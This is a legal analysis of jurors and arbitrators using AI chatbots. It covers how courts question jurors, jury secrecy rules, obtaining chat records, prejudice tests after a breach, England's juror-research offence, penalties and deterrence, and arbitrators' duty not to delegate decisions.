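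Courts disagree more about how thoroughly a judge must investigate. In *State v. Ebenezer Byrd* (New Jersey Courts, 2025), the New Jersey Supreme Court reviewed an inquiry that consisted of a few questions at the bench. Three men were on trial in early 2019 for a murder committed ten years before. A woman called the public defender's office to say that a friend of hers worked with one of the jurors at Monmouth Medical Center. She said the juror had been googling the case, showing colleagues articles about it, and saying she would find all the defendants guilty. The message passed through several people before it reached the judge, and in one version the juror was texting a defendant, who was in custody without a phone. But the caller had correctly named the juror's workplace, which the juror apparently hadn't mentioned in court.

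The trial judge called the juror to the bench while the rest of the jury sat in the room. He asked whether she had been in contact with anything from outside the courtroom "in terms of any posting or newspaper articles". She said she had not and that she could be fair. The judge found her candid and did not inquire further. The jury convicted all three men, who received life sentences.

The Supreme Court unanimously held this inadequate. A judge must first decide whether an allegation is plausible, and should state that finding on the record. If it is plausible enough to justify questioning the juror, the questions have to address it. This judge had asked what the juror had come across, but not whether she had searched for anything or talked to anyone about the case. Her own belief that she could be fair was not enough, because the judge had to decide that for himself from her answers to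 specific factual questions. He should also have questioned her in open court with the lawyers present and the other jurors out of the room. The court offered neutral examples, such as "Have you talked about this case at work?", but declined to write a script.

The trial judge's wording would work even less well for AI. A juror who had asked a chatbot about the murder might sincerely think that a question about postings and newspaper articles did not cover it. A judge following *Byrd* would have to ask whether the juror had asked a search engine or an AI program anything about the case, the people in it or the law, and whether she had used AI to summarise her notes or an exhibit. If she had only searched, the judge would need to ask if an AI-written answer appeared above the results and if she read it. The judge would also want to know which program she used, whether the conversation still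 exists, and whom she told.

Even well-aimed questions depend on the juror's honesty. Most of the students caught going online in Carstens Namie's mock trial did not admit it on the questionnaire, although they had nothing to lose. A juror questioned in open court may face contempt, so she has more reason to lie. But a judge's direct question is much harder to avoid than a form, and lying to the judge risks a more serious penalty than the research would have brought.

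### Questions to the other jurors

If the juror admits to a breach, the judge must find out whether what she learned reached the other jurors. *Byrd* requires the judge to ask her whether she shared anything, even by accident, and then to decide whether to question the others individually, which no fixed rule requires.

In a case that Farb and Tyner describe, North Carolina's Supreme Court approved a lighter approach, in which the judge asked the jury as a whole whether anyone had broken any of the court's instructions. Asking the whole jury is quick and singles nobody out, but a juror has to confess in front of the other 11. It also works only for jurors who know what the instructions cover, and a juror who thinks of a chatbot as a kind of dictionary may stay silent in good faith.

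Questioning jurors individually can also expose them to the information the judge is asking about. If a judge asks each juror, "Did you hear that ChatGPT said the defendant had a previous conviction?", jurors who hadn't heard the claim will learn of it from the question. In *Byrd*, the trial judge said he had kept his questions narrow partly to avoid tainting the jury with an allegation that somebody might have made up, and New Jersey's Attorney General warned the Supreme Court about the effects of excessive questioning. Judges can avoid this problem by starting with open questions, such as whether anyone has mentioned information from outside the courtroom, and asking about specifics only with jurors who say yes.

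### What jury secrecy allows a court to ask

When someone challenges a verdict's validity, Federal Rule of Evidence 606(b) limits what American courts can ask jurors. A juror may not testify about anything said or done during deliberations, the effect of anything on her own or another juror's vote, or any juror's reasoning. She may still testify about whether "extraneous prejudicial information was improperly brought to the jury's attention" and about outside influence, such as a threat or a bribe.

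If a juror asked Gemini what "malice" means and read the answer to the others, any of them may testify that she did so and what the answer said, but not whether it influenced anyone's vote.

A 1989 committee comment on Minnesota's version of the rule, published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, calls it a "reasoned compromise". Nothing would check the jury's conduct if courts never looked behind a verdict, but unlimited inquiry would make jurors speak less freely and leave no verdict final, since a losing party could always hope to find a juror with regrets. The compromise also spares courts from relying on doubtful evidence, because a juror who committed misconduct has every reason to say that it made no difference and may not know whether it did. State law varies on the details, and some states have no counterpart to the federal rule, as Miller (2014) notes in a teaching text.

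England reaches a similar position through a rule of evidence and a criminal offence. Appeal courts generally refuse to hear what jurors said during deliberations, but they will hear evidence that outside material reached the jury. It is also an offence to disclose or seek out what jurors said, argued or voted, with exceptions that let jurors report suspected wrongdoing to the court or the police and let the authorities investigate it. The judges in *Hicks* could therefore consider what the juror had searched for and told the others, but had to assess its effect without evidence of how the jury deliberated.

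Because jury secrecy prevents a court from asking whether a chatbot's answer swayed anyone, the court has to infer the answer's probable effect from its text. If the conversation is lost, the court may have only the juror's recollection, and she may remember the conclusion but not the qualifications.

The exception also fits some uses of AI badly. If a juror photographs an exhibit and asks a chatbot to explain it, a court would probably treat the explanation as outside information, because it is an opinion on the evidence from outside the trial. If she instead asks an assistant to condense her own notes, every fact in the summary comes from the trial. One side could argue that using the summary is only part of how she thought about the case, which the rule protects. The other side could reply that the summary left out testimony that she didn't choose to omit. The second argument seems better,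 but the wording of the rule doesn't settle the question.

Before a verdict, Rule 606(b) does not apply, and a judge can ask more. Judges still avoid asking jurors how they are leaning, because the question can pressure a juror in the minority to give way. Being able to ask more is another reason to catch a breach during the trial. In *Byrd*, more than six years after the trial, the Supreme Court ordered a new hearing at which a judge would question the same juror.

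### What AI leaves on devices and with providers

If the juror denies everything, or can't remember what the chatbot wrote, the remaining evidence is on her devices and in her accounts. Different records answer different questions:

| Record | What it can show | What it may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation saved in a chatbot account | The questions and answers, usually with dates | Conversations no longer saved |
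| Search and browsing history | Searches made and pages opened | The text of any AI-written summary above the results |
| An AI company's records about an account | Who held the account and when somebody used it | What the user asked, unless the company also kept the conversation |
| A phone company's records of calls and texts | Numbers and times | Anything typed into a search engine or chatbot |

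A saved AI conversation gives a court better evidence of a juror's research than a browsing history does. The browsing history shows that she opened a page, but not which paragraph she read, while the chat log records her exact questions and the full replies. Her questions may also reveal what she was unsure about.

Whether a record of a chatbot conversation survives depends mostly on the user. Conversations normally stay in an account until the user deletes them. Under the policies OpenAI and Anthropic had published by the end of 2025, the companies removed deleted conversations from their systems within about 30 days, unless they had to keep them for legal or security reasons. Google kept Gemini activity for 18 months by default, but users could change the period. Companies revise these policies, and courts sometimes override them. For several months in 2025, a federal court hearing The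 New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI required the company to keep even conversations users had deleted.

If an inquiry is delayed by a few weeks, the court may therefore lose the evidence. American prosecutors can require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days while they apply for legal authority to see them, and can renew the request. Defence lawyers have no such power and need the judge to act. The simplest step is for the judge to order the juror, when she is first questioned, to keep her devices and accounts as they are. She wouldn't have to show them to anyone yet.

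### Who can be made to hand the records over

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 determines much of what a court can get from a company. The Act generally prevents providers from releasing the contents of users' communications in civil suits, as Eisenberg, a fellow at the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), explained in a statement he co-wrote. Police can usually get the contents with a search warrant, and basic account details through a less demanding legal process. A provider may also release a message if the sender or the intended recipient consents.

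In *Juror Number One v. Superior Court*, a California court used that last exception to reach a juror's Facebook posts. The juror had served on a criminal trial that lasted about two months and ended in guilty verdicts. Another juror then declared that Juror Number One had posted comments about the evidence and invited his friends to respond. Juror Number One admitted at a hearing to posting several times, including once about the evidence (Balasubramani, 2012, *Court Orders Facebooking Juror to Disclose Additional Facebook Posts*). The trial judge called this clear misconduct but did not know how far it went. After Facebook resisted a defence subpoena, the judge ordered the juror to give the court the posts he made during the trial for private review, and to consent to Facebook's releasing them.

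The appeal court upheld the order in May 2012. It reasoned that even if the Act protected the posts, the order compelled the juror, not Facebook. It also rejected his objections under the Fourth and Fifth Amendments, which protect people against unreasonable searches and self-incrimination. A concurring judge agreed because there was already evidence of misconduct, but warned against "fishing expeditions" where there was none. *Juror must reveal Facebook profile records* (Green, 2012) reported that the state's Supreme Court declined to review the case that August, so the order stood.

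EFF objected that consent under a judge's order isn't consent. That is a good objection to ordering the juror to consent, but it would have made little difference to the outcome. Eisenberg and his co-author accepted that litigants could seek communications from the user, although they thought a juror deserved particular protection because he wasn't a party. Facebook had already given the juror copies of his posts, and Balasubramani wondered why the judge hadn't simply ordered the juror to produce them under threat of contempt.

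The same direct order would work for chatbots. A judge can order the juror to open her account and produce the conversations from the trial, then inspect them privately before either side sees anything. The judge then doesn't have to decide how the Stored Communications Act applies to chatbots, which is less clear because Congress wrote it with messages between people in mind. The company that runs the chatbot is arguably the recipient of the juror's messages, and so might be free to release them without her consent. A company concerned about its users' privacy would argue the opposite.

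But the California judge already had an admission, and in most suspected cases of AI consultation there won't be one. Unlike a Facebook post, a conversation with a chatbot has no audience to report it. The court may therefore need the log to establish misconduct, but under the concurring judge's reasoning, it would need evidence of misconduct before demanding the log.

### The request for a juror's phone records in the Clancy case

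In a Massachusetts case this autumn, a judge refused such a request. Lindsay Clancy stood trial for murdering her three young children. She did not dispute killing them, but her lawyers said she had postpartum psychosis and was not criminally responsible. The judge, William Sullivan, declared a mistrial on 4 September 2026 because the jury could not agree. Eleven jurors favoured finding her not responsible, and one wanted to convict.

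In a motion filed on 18 September, Lindsay Clancy's lawyer asked the judge to question the lone juror about his alleged phone use during deliberations and his honesty in jury selection. The lawyer also requested a record of the juror's calls and texts from 8 a.m. to 4.30 p.m. on every day of deliberations (Casey, 2026, *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge to investigate the lone juror*). At a hearing on 2 November, the defence also alleged that another juror had seen him scrolling on the phone, and that he had researched terms connected with the evidence. The juror's lawyer replied that the account showed at most a phone in his hand, and that the court had let every juror keep one (Castro, 2026, *Lindsay Clancy case back in court*). No court has found the allegations to be true, and they did not mention AI.

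On 21 October, Sullivan refused to hold a hearing on the juror's conduct. He wrote that judges may not probe how a juror reasoned or what the jury said in its deliberations (Lund, *Lindsay Clancy murder trial*, 2026). On 9 November, he also refused to order the release of the phone records or to have the juror examined under oath. He said the records were not relevant to the defence's motion or to any retrial, and that releasing them would intrude on the juror's privacy and "discourage citizens from being willing to serve as jurors in the future" (ABC News, *Judge denies Lindsay Clancy's motion to dismiss case*, 2026).

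The state's highest court has since agreed to hear Clancy's appeal (Hawthorne, *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Agrees To Hear Lindsay Clancy Appeal*, 2026). Arguments are expected in January 2027 (EconoTimes, *Massachusetts Court To Review Clancy Bid To Block Possible Retrial*, 2026), and the retrial is due to begin on 29 March. The appeal argues that Sullivan should have questioned the juror before declaring a mistrial (ABC News, *Lindsay Clancy files appeal ahead of March 2027 retrial*, 2026), so it may not settle when a court can obtain a juror's records.

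The ruling is narrow. Clancy had no conviction to overturn and already faced a new trial before a new jury. She wanted to prevent that trial, but Sullivan held that information emerging after the mistrial could not show he had been wrong to declare it. A defendant serving a life sentence, like those in *Byrd*, could give a much stronger reason for needing to know what a juror read. The request was also poorly suited to finding out whether the juror had done research, because it sought a list of calls and texts rather than his search history or chatbot account, which might have shown whether he looked anything up.

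### Why detectors of AI-written text do not help

An AI-text detector, which estimates whether a person or an AI wrote a passage, is a poor substitute for searching jurors' phones. A verdict is usually a word or two on a form, and the notes that jurors send to judges are mostly too short to test. Even a reliable result on a longer note would show only that AI had helped to write it, not that the juror had asked AI about the case.

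Judges and arbitrators do write reasons, so there is text to run through an AI detector. Early detectors were very poor. OpenAI's, which the company withdrew in 2023, caught 26% of AI-written texts in its tests and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. The best are now much better. In 2025 the economists Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas tested several on material such as news articles, reviews and extracts from novels, and the best commercial product made almost no errors on longer passages. These rates may not hold for legal decisions, which use stock phrases, quote statutes at length and often repeat the parties' submissions. If a party's lawyer drafted a submission with AI and the arbitrator quoted two pages of it, the detector could correctly flag those pages even though the arbitrator had not used AI.

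Even a low error rate can make a large share of accusations false when AI wrote few of the decisions. Suppose AI wrote 50 of 1,000 awards, and a detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 45 awards correctly and about ten wrongly, so nearly one accusation in five would be false. With the error rates of OpenAI's withdrawn detector, it would flag 13 correctly and about 86 wrongly. The first result might justify questioning an arbitrator, but neither would justify annulling an award without other evidence. Detectors also miss arbitrators who ask a chatbot which side should win and then write the award without its help.

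### The cost to jurors

Without a way to detect AI use, a court that wants more than a juror's word has to search her devices, and a search for one conversation can expose much else. A phone may hold medical records, messages from other people and confidential work documents. A chatbot account can reveal even more, since people ask chatbots about their health, marriages and debts. Jurors did not choose to be involved in the case, and most of what the search would find is unrelated to it.

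A court can reduce this burden by limiting an order to the dates of the trial and to material about the case, and by having the judge or an independent examiner review the material first. The order in *Juror Number One* included some of these limits. They work better for a chatbot account, where conversations are usually separate and dated, than for a whole phone.

Sullivan's other concern, that searches would put people off serving, is plausible, but he cited no figures and the effect could be small. A summons is compulsory, and few people called will have heard of a court examining a juror's phone. Jurors may also find a narrow search after a specific, credible report easier to accept than one prompted by an unpopular vote. Castro reports that the lone juror's lawyer said at the November hearing in the Clancy case that, if the defence's evidence was enough, future jurors would learn to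 "agree with the majority or potentially be investigated".

This objection is stronger than the one about recruitment because it concerns the verdict. Losing parties look for misconduct only once they know who voted against them, so they want to see the phone of the juror who held out. Prosecutors told Sullivan that statements made after the mistrial also raised questions about other jurors' phones, and that an inquiry into one juror could spread to all 12. A court can partly protect dissenters by requiring direct evidence of research before it looks at any device, and by applying the same standard to jurors in the majority. But most private uses of AI will never meet that standard, because the only direct evidence is usually the record the court would be asking to see.

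## Retrials, fines and prison after a proven breach

Once a court finds that a juror used outside information, it has to decide whether the verdict can stand and what should happen to the juror. Different rules govern the two decisions, and one can go ahead without the other. In *Attorney General v Fraill & Anor* (2011), the same judges sat first as the High Court to decide whether the juror Joanne Fraill was in contempt, and then as the Court of Appeal to decide whether to quash the conviction of a man she had helped to try. Sometimes a breach leads to neither a quashed conviction nor a punishment. After the breach at Isleworth, the protesters' convictions stood, and 15 months later prosecutors still had not decided whether to charge Juror 5.

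### The English prejudice test

A judge who learns of a breach during the trial can give the jury a stern direction, discharge one juror or discharge the whole jury. Starting again is least wasteful early in the trial. Curcio reports that after the mistrial in the suit against Chris Brown, the judge immediately began choosing new jurors from a pool the court had already assembled.

After the verdict, only an appeal court can act, and it applies the test from the Court of Appeal's *Thompson & Ors v R* (2010). The court first finds out what the outside material was. If the material "strikes at the fairness of the trial", because the jury considered something adverse to the defendant that he had no proper opportunity to answer, the conviction is likely to be unsafe. If the material does not affect the safety of the conviction, the appeal fails, however deliberate the breach.

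Earlier decisions had upheld some convictions and quashed others. In *Regina v Marshall and Crump* (2007), court staff found that jurors had downloaded material about the charges, but the convictions stood because nothing in it could have harmed the defendants. In *Thakrar and Another v Regina* (2008), a juror found prejudicial information about a defendant online and told the other jurors. The trial judge clearly directed them to disregard it, but the appeal court quashed the conviction because there was a real possibility that one or more of them would not. The experiments on inadmissible evidence suggest that the court's concern was justified.

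The appeal that gave *Thompson* its name is the closest English precedent for a case in which a juror's chatbot conversation has been lost. Benjamin Thompson had stabbed his former girlfriend and said he had acted in self-defence. The jury convicted him of causing grievous bodily harm with intent, by ten votes to two. A juror, supported by five others, then wrote to the judge, mainly to complain about how stressful the deliberations had been. The juror also mentioned that one member of the jury had produced five pages of questions after doing "homework" on the internet about the case and legal terminology. Nobody established what he had read. The Court of Appeal assumed that the allegation was true, decided that no further investigation was needed and dismissed the appeal. It reasoned that the juror would have said so in such a detailed letter if the jury had based its verdict on the research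 instead of the judge's directions.

That reasoning is weak on the most important point, because the letter's author could describe what the juror said to the others, but not what he had read or how it had affected his own vote. The verdict was ten to two, the minimum majority for a full jury, so one vote could have changed the outcome.

### The American presumption of prejudice

American law starts from *Remmer v. United States* (1954), a Supreme Court case about attempted bribery. During Remmer's trial for tax evasion, somebody suggested to a juror that he could profit from a favourable verdict. The juror told the judge, who told the prosecutors, and the FBI investigated while the trial went on. Remmer's lawyers learned of this only after the conviction. The Supreme Court held that any private communication with a juror about a pending case is "presumptively prejudicial", so the government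 has to show at a hearing that it was harmless.

Courts disagree about how much of this presumption survives. In *Smith v. Phillips* (1982), the Supreme Court said the remedy for suspected juror bias is a hearing where the defendant has the opportunity to prove the bias. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took this to mean that the burden of proof had moved to the defendant. Several other appeals courts have kept the presumption but apply it in fewer situations.

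In a recent Tenth Circuit case, a technician entered a jury room to show jurors how to play video evidence. According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Who's Allowed in the Jury Room?* (2025), the court refused to presume prejudice because the trial judge had announced the visit in open court and nobody had objected. The court added that any error was harmless. The technician had stayed for between five and 20 minutes, and no juror remembered speaking to him. By contrast, no judge has authorised a juror's secret conversation with a chatbot, and it may deal with the question the jury must decide.

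Still, a prosecutor could argue that *Remmer* is about people who approach jurors, whereas a juror who opens a chatbot approaches it herself. Some courts also treat legal research differently from factual research. In *United States v. Cheyenne* (1988), jurors had looked up words in a dictionary, and the Eighth Circuit declined to presume prejudice because they had not obtained any facts about the case. By that reasoning, a court would not presume prejudice when a juror has asked a chatbot what "recklessness" means, although jurors admit to looking up legal terms more often than anything else. A wrong definition can be as harmful as a wrong fact. The judge who sentenced the Cardiff juror said that the jury might have based its verdicts on a misunderstanding of joint enterprise, according to Nation.Cymru.

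Trial judges have considerable freedom in deciding whether outside material affected a verdict. In a civil case about the disclosure of intimate images, the Fifth Circuit (2026) repeated that it gives "great weight" to a trial judge's finding that such material did not interfere with any juror's decision. That finding may be hard to make, and just as hard to review, if nobody can read the material.

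### When nobody saved the chatbot's answer

Both tests assume that a court can find out what the juror saw. When the conversation is gone, the result depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Under *Remmer*, the government must show that an answer nobody can read was harmless, so the defendant has a good chance of a new trial. If the defendant must prove prejudice, he will probably lose because nobody can read the answer. An English appeal court does not require proof of actual bias, but it will not speculate. In both *Thompson* and *Hicks*, it upheld convictions without knowing everything the juror had read.

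The court can ask the juror and anyone she told what they remember. It could also have an expert put the same question to the same program many times. Suppose the juror asked for the legal meaning of "recklessness", and the expert gets 100 definitions, all consistent with the judge's. At the usual 95% confidence level, fewer than about 3% of the program's answers to that question would be inconsistent with the judge's definition. That would be fairly good evidence that the juror did not read anything harmful.

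The test works only if the expert can reproduce the conditions. The juror must remember her exact wording, the company must still offer the same version of the model, and the answer must not have depended on earlier messages or on personal details that the program had stored. These conditions matter far more for a question about whether the defendant seemed guilty than for a request for a definition. Repeating the question is also better at showing that a harmful answer was likely than at proving that this juror never received one.

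Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A judge should therefore not dismiss a juror's long discussion of the evidence as trivial just because it was with a chatbot. But a chatbot that defines a legal term is not trying to persuade the juror, and the study did not test jurors who had heard both sides for days, so it gives no reason to presume that every use of AI changed a vote.

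The content of the question is a better guide. If a juror admits asking a chatbot whether a witness was lying, and the answer is lost, a court could reasonably order a new trial unless the prosecution shows that the answer was harmless. Applying that rule to every lost conversation would be dangerous, because a juror who regretted a verdict could undo it by claiming to have consulted a chatbot and deleted the chat. A court would at least need some evidence of the consultation besides the juror's word.

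### The English offence of researching a case

Since 13 April 2015, section 20A of the *Juries Act 1974* has made it a crime for jurors in England and Wales to research their case. The prosecution must prove that the juror intentionally sought information when she knew, or ought reasonably to have known, that it was or might be relevant to the case. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, a fine or both, and a prosecution requires the Attorney General's consent.

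The section fits chatbots well, although Parliament passed it years before ChatGPT. One of its examples of seeking information is "asking a question", and it does not specify whom or what the juror must ask. The examples are not exhaustive, so the section can also cover a program that works offline. Relevant information includes the people involved in the case, the law relating to it, the law of evidence and court procedure. The section therefore plainly covers a juror who asks a chatbot what joint enterprise means.

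Accidental and mixed uses are less clear. The juror who searches for her mother's medicine and sees an AI summary has a defence, because the Act exempts information that someone needs for a reason unconnected with the case. A juror who has an AI assistant shorten her notes can argue that she already had all the information and sought none. The section does not cover someone who asks a chatbot about the case after receiving a summons but before being sworn in, like the prospective juror in Georgia, because the offence applies only from the swearing-in until the juror's discharge.

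The Crown Prosecution Service's *Juror Misconduct Offences* (2022) explains that sharing the results of forbidden research with another juror is a separate crime. It is also a crime for a juror to act in a way that could reasonably lead someone to conclude that they intend to decide the case on something other than the evidence. This offence might apply to a juror who asked a chatbot for a verdict. A conviction also disqualifies the juror from jury service for ten years.

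Before 2015, courts punished juror research as contempt, but the High Court case *Attorney General v Dallas* (2012) shows that lawyers and judges could differ over what intention had to be proved. Theodora Dallas, a university lecturer, was a juror in a trial for grievous bodily harm in Luton in July 2011. She told the other jurors that the defendant's earlier conviction had involved an allegation of rape. She said she had come across a newspaper article by chance while looking up the word "grievous" in Greek, her first language. The judges did not believe her and found her in contempt. Her barrister then complained that he had prepared for a test of whether she intended to risk prejudicing the trial, while the judges had asked whether she deliberately disobeyed the trial judge and so created that risk.

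The new offence removes that argument, since the prosecution does not have to prove disobedience or an intention to affect the trial. The Law Commission recommended it in 2013 and said it would make the limits clearer and more consistent for jurors. The offence has not obviously made sentences heavier.

### Sentences and costs

| Juror | Sentenced | Penalty | What happened to the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
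| Theodora Dallas, Luton | January 2012 | Six months in prison, of which she was to serve three | Retrial, at which the victim gave evidence again |
| Jury foreman, New Jersey state court | March 2012 | $500 fine | Deadlock and mistrial |
| James Smith, Liverpool | June 2016 | Nine months, suspended for 12 months, and a £900 fine | Abandoned, wasting about £80,000 |
| Juror in federal court, New Jersey | June 2021 | $11,227 fine | Mistrial |
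| Jason Carr, Chester | May 2023 | Six months in prison | New trial, at which vulnerable witnesses gave evidence again |
| Juror in Cardiff | October 2025 | Four months in prison | New jury, which convicted one man of murder |

Dallas denied contempt and received six months, and Carr received the same under the new offence after pleading guilty. In *Dallas*, the High Court called an effective prison sentence "virtually inevitable" for jurors who misuse the internet. Smith avoided an effective prison sentence, although his term was nominally longer than six months. Like Dallas, he faced contempt proceedings, because his trial took place in 2014, before the offence existed.

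American penalties vary widely. The New Jersey foreman had looked up the sentence the defendant might receive, according to Sills Cummis (2012), a law firm. In another case, the same judge, Peter Doyne, did not punish a juror. He found that her research might have been a "genuine, though perhaps reckless, mistake", so wilfulness was not proven beyond reasonable doubt, as Gibbons Law Alert's *Ooops, They Did it Again* reports. A juror who did not realise that an AI summary counted as research could rely on the same defence, but an English court could ask whether she should have realised. American courts can also imprison jurors. In February 2025, a former federal juror in Guam received 30 days in prison and a $2,000 fine for contempt, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Districts of Guam & the Northern Mariana Islands.

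The judge based the federal fine in New Jersey on what the court had spent on the jury. It covered the jurors' daily fees, mileage and meals, and the offending juror accounted for only $311.82 of it, Law & Crime reports. It did not cover the time of the judge or the lawyers. In Smith's case, the courts and the prosecution service lost about £80,000, according to *Two jurors found guilty of contempt of court* (2016), a British government announcement. His £900 fine was about 1% of that. Neither figure includes the burden on witnesses. The victim in the Luton case, who had suffered prolonged torture, had to testify for a whole day at the second trial.

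The New Jersey foreman's jury deadlocked, but the other five trials stopped because the court learned of the breach. Those five breaches cost the courts money only because they were detected. Court administrators therefore have little financial reason to look harder for breaches, even though an undetected breach is worse for the defendant.

### Places with and without an offence

When the *Lehrmann* jury was discharged in 2022, jurors in the Australian Capital Territory could not be punished for doing outside research, the legal magazine LSJ reported. In April 2024 the territory's legislature made such research an offence, and the ACT Government (2024) said this would help prevent retrials. The same bill introduced majority verdicts.

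Under section 42BA of the Australian Capital Territory's *Juries Act 1967*, a juror in a criminal trial who makes an improper inquiry about any matter relating to it can go to prison for up to two years. One of the section's examples is bringing research papers into the jury room, as the *Lehrmann* juror did. The section's list of inquiries includes asking a question "of another person", which does not naturally describe a chatbot, but it also includes "conducting any research", so the difference from the English text probably has little practical effect.

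New South Wales created its offence much earlier, in the *Jury Amendment Act 2004*, and it covers inquiries about the accused or any matter relevant to the trial. The NSW Bar Association's *Own inquiries by a juror* explains that a judge who learns that a juror has committed the offence must discharge that juror, whatever the juror's motive. Queensland's offence covers only inquiries about the defendant, according to the Hearsay article. A Queensland juror who asks a chatbot about the defendant's past risks two years in prison, but one who asks about the law can be punished only for contempt.

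Researchers could in theory use these differences to measure the effect of making a breach an offence, but nobody appears to have compared how often jurors break the rule in the different states. Counting prosecutions would not work, because places without the offence have no prosecutions. The territory's change in 2024 would have allowed a useful before-and-after comparison if someone had surveyed its jurors beforehand.

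### Whether penalties deter

Suppose a juror who consults AI has a 1% chance of being caught and fined $11,227. Her expected fine is 0.01 × $11,227, or about $112. If she knew these figures and cared only about money, she would break the rule whenever the answer was worth more than $112 to her. At a 0.1% chance, the expected fine would be about $11. A 1% chance of a six-month sentence, of which she would serve three months, amounts to less than one expected day in prison.

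The calculation leaves out other influences on whether jurors obey. Most people dislike a small risk of disaster more than the average loss would suggest, and the official penalty may be the smaller part of the disaster. Dallas, for example, resigned from her lectureship. Many jurors also obey because they think they should. But jurors who have never heard of anyone being caught may assume the risk is zero, in which case a larger fine would not deter them.

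A single average probability of discovery also leaves out the juror's best way of avoiding punishment, which is to keep quiet. In the illustrative figures used earlier, courts discover a quarter of breaches that jurors share and one in 100 of the rest. If every discovered juror pays the New Jersey fine, a juror who tells the others what she read has an expected fine of about $2,807, compared with about $112 for one who says nothing. Silence cuts her expected fine by 96%, so the penalty discourages sharing much more strongly than it discourages research. Her silence may protect the other 11 jurors from a chatbot's answer, but it also makes the breach harder to find.

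Doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment in this arithmetic, but Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Much of the research it covers concerns street crime and long prison terms, so the finding may not fully apply to jurors, most of whom have clean records and would be horrified by any conviction.

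A study of tax evasion is closer to a juror's situation because it concerns mostly law-abiding people who know that nobody is watching. Kleven and colleagues examined the returns of more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Evasion was close to zero on income that employers or banks also reported, but substantial on income that only the taxpayer reported. Letters threatening an audit led people to declare more of this self-reported income, even though the penalty had not increased. A juror's chatbot use resembles income that nobody else reports. Judges could threaten to check for it, but they have no routine audit to back up the threat.

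No published data appear to show that jurors broke the rule less often after a new penalty came in. The closest evidence is the UCL surveys in England, which found that jurors understood the ban better after the courts introduced the notice with the prison gate. The surveys did not establish whether fewer jurors then did research. An increase in prosecutions could equally reflect better reporting or worse behaviour.

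Individual cases show that the threat of punishment does not deter everyone. The Luton judge reminded Dallas's jury about a juror who had recently used Facebook and had "severe problems" as a result. The evening after that warning, Dallas searched for the defendant. Carr looked up the Contempt of Court Act while serving as a juror. But jurors whom the threat did deter do not appear in the court records.

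### Penalties and the willingness to report

Courts mostly rely on jurors to report one another, and harsh penalties could discourage such reports. A juror may be willing to see a colleague corrected but not imprisoned for reading a Guardian article. When the English offences came into force in 2015, Scottish Legal News reported that some judges feared the change would harm the relationship between judge and jury, which one judge described as a partnership. If a court doubled its fine and reports fell by half, the expected fine would stay at $112, but the court would discover half as many tainted juries.

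The law does protect jurors who come forward. The English rules on jury secrecy, for instance, make exceptions for reporting misconduct. *Thompson* also made reporting part of the jury's collective responsibility, which gives a reluctant juror a better reason to come forward than personal disapproval. These protections help only if jurors know about them. Juror 4 needed three attempts to report the breach at Isleworth.

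The threat of prison also did not keep every juror quiet in the known cases. In Luton, a juror told Dallas to stop talking and went to an usher the same day. Two of the Chester jurors reported Carr before any verdict. This is only modest evidence against the objection, because if fear of the penalty kept all 12 jurors quiet, the case would probably never become known. Thomas found that 14% of jurors would not have felt comfortable doing anything, but that was before the new offence, and nobody appears to have measured whether the share has changed.

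The conflict would be smaller if courts treated jurors who own up differently from those who hide what they did. The Crown Prosecution Service says research offences are expected to lead to prosecution. Its examples of cases that may not deserve prosecution involve jurors who reveal deliberations because they have had second thoughts about the verdict, and none involves a juror who admits research before the verdict. Judges could tell jurors at the start that anyone who promptly admits using a chatbot, and keeps the conversation, will normally leave the jury without punishment. Some jurors might use this to escape a long trial, but judges would learn of breaches that nobody else could have reported, and could read what the chatbot had written while the trial could still be saved.

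## Limits on AI use by arbitrators

The limits on arbitrators come mainly from contract, institutional rules and arbitration law, and the offences that cover jurors do not apply. An arbitrator who sits alone and works on her own computer has no colleagues who might notice if she consults AI, but the losing side's lawyers have a strong incentive to read her written reasons closely. She may also have to research the law, which a juror must never do, so a total ban on research would make little sense.

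### The duty not to delegate

While the rule for jurors mainly concerns what information reaches them, the main rule for arbitrators is that they must not delegate their decision to anyone else. Justice Martin Sheehan explained this duty at length in the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), when he annulled an award that cited invented authorities.

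Sheehan reasoned that the parties choose an arbitrator for her expertise and integrity and are entitled to a decision that is really hers. Her duty to keep deliberations secret also bars her from discussing the case with outsiders while she is considering it. And if she makes up her mind and has a program write the justification, she loses the chance to test her decision by writing the reasons herself. Sheehan quoted a remark by Quebec's Court of Appeal that judges often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it.

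The duty does not require an arbitrator to work without help. Sheehan accepted that decision-makers may use research assistants, clerks and translators and consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons for their decisions. He saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, but he warned that anything entered into one joins the system's database and may later reach other users. That warning is too broad, because many paid services promise not to train on customers' material. But uploading the record still discloses it to an outside company.

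An arbitrator who uploads the whole record of a building dispute, asks a chatbot who should win and adopts its answer breaks the rule against delegation, even though she has used no outside information. If she instead asks how long concrete takes to cure in winter and then weighs the experts' evidence herself, she has not delegated the decision, but she has used information that the parties had no chance to answer. Arbitration law has a separate remedy for this second problem. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) cites *P v D* (2019), in which the English High Court set aside an award because it rested on a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. The law firm suggests that an English court could treat authorities invented by AI in the same way if the tribunal introduced them without letting the parties comment.

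### What the professional guidelines allow

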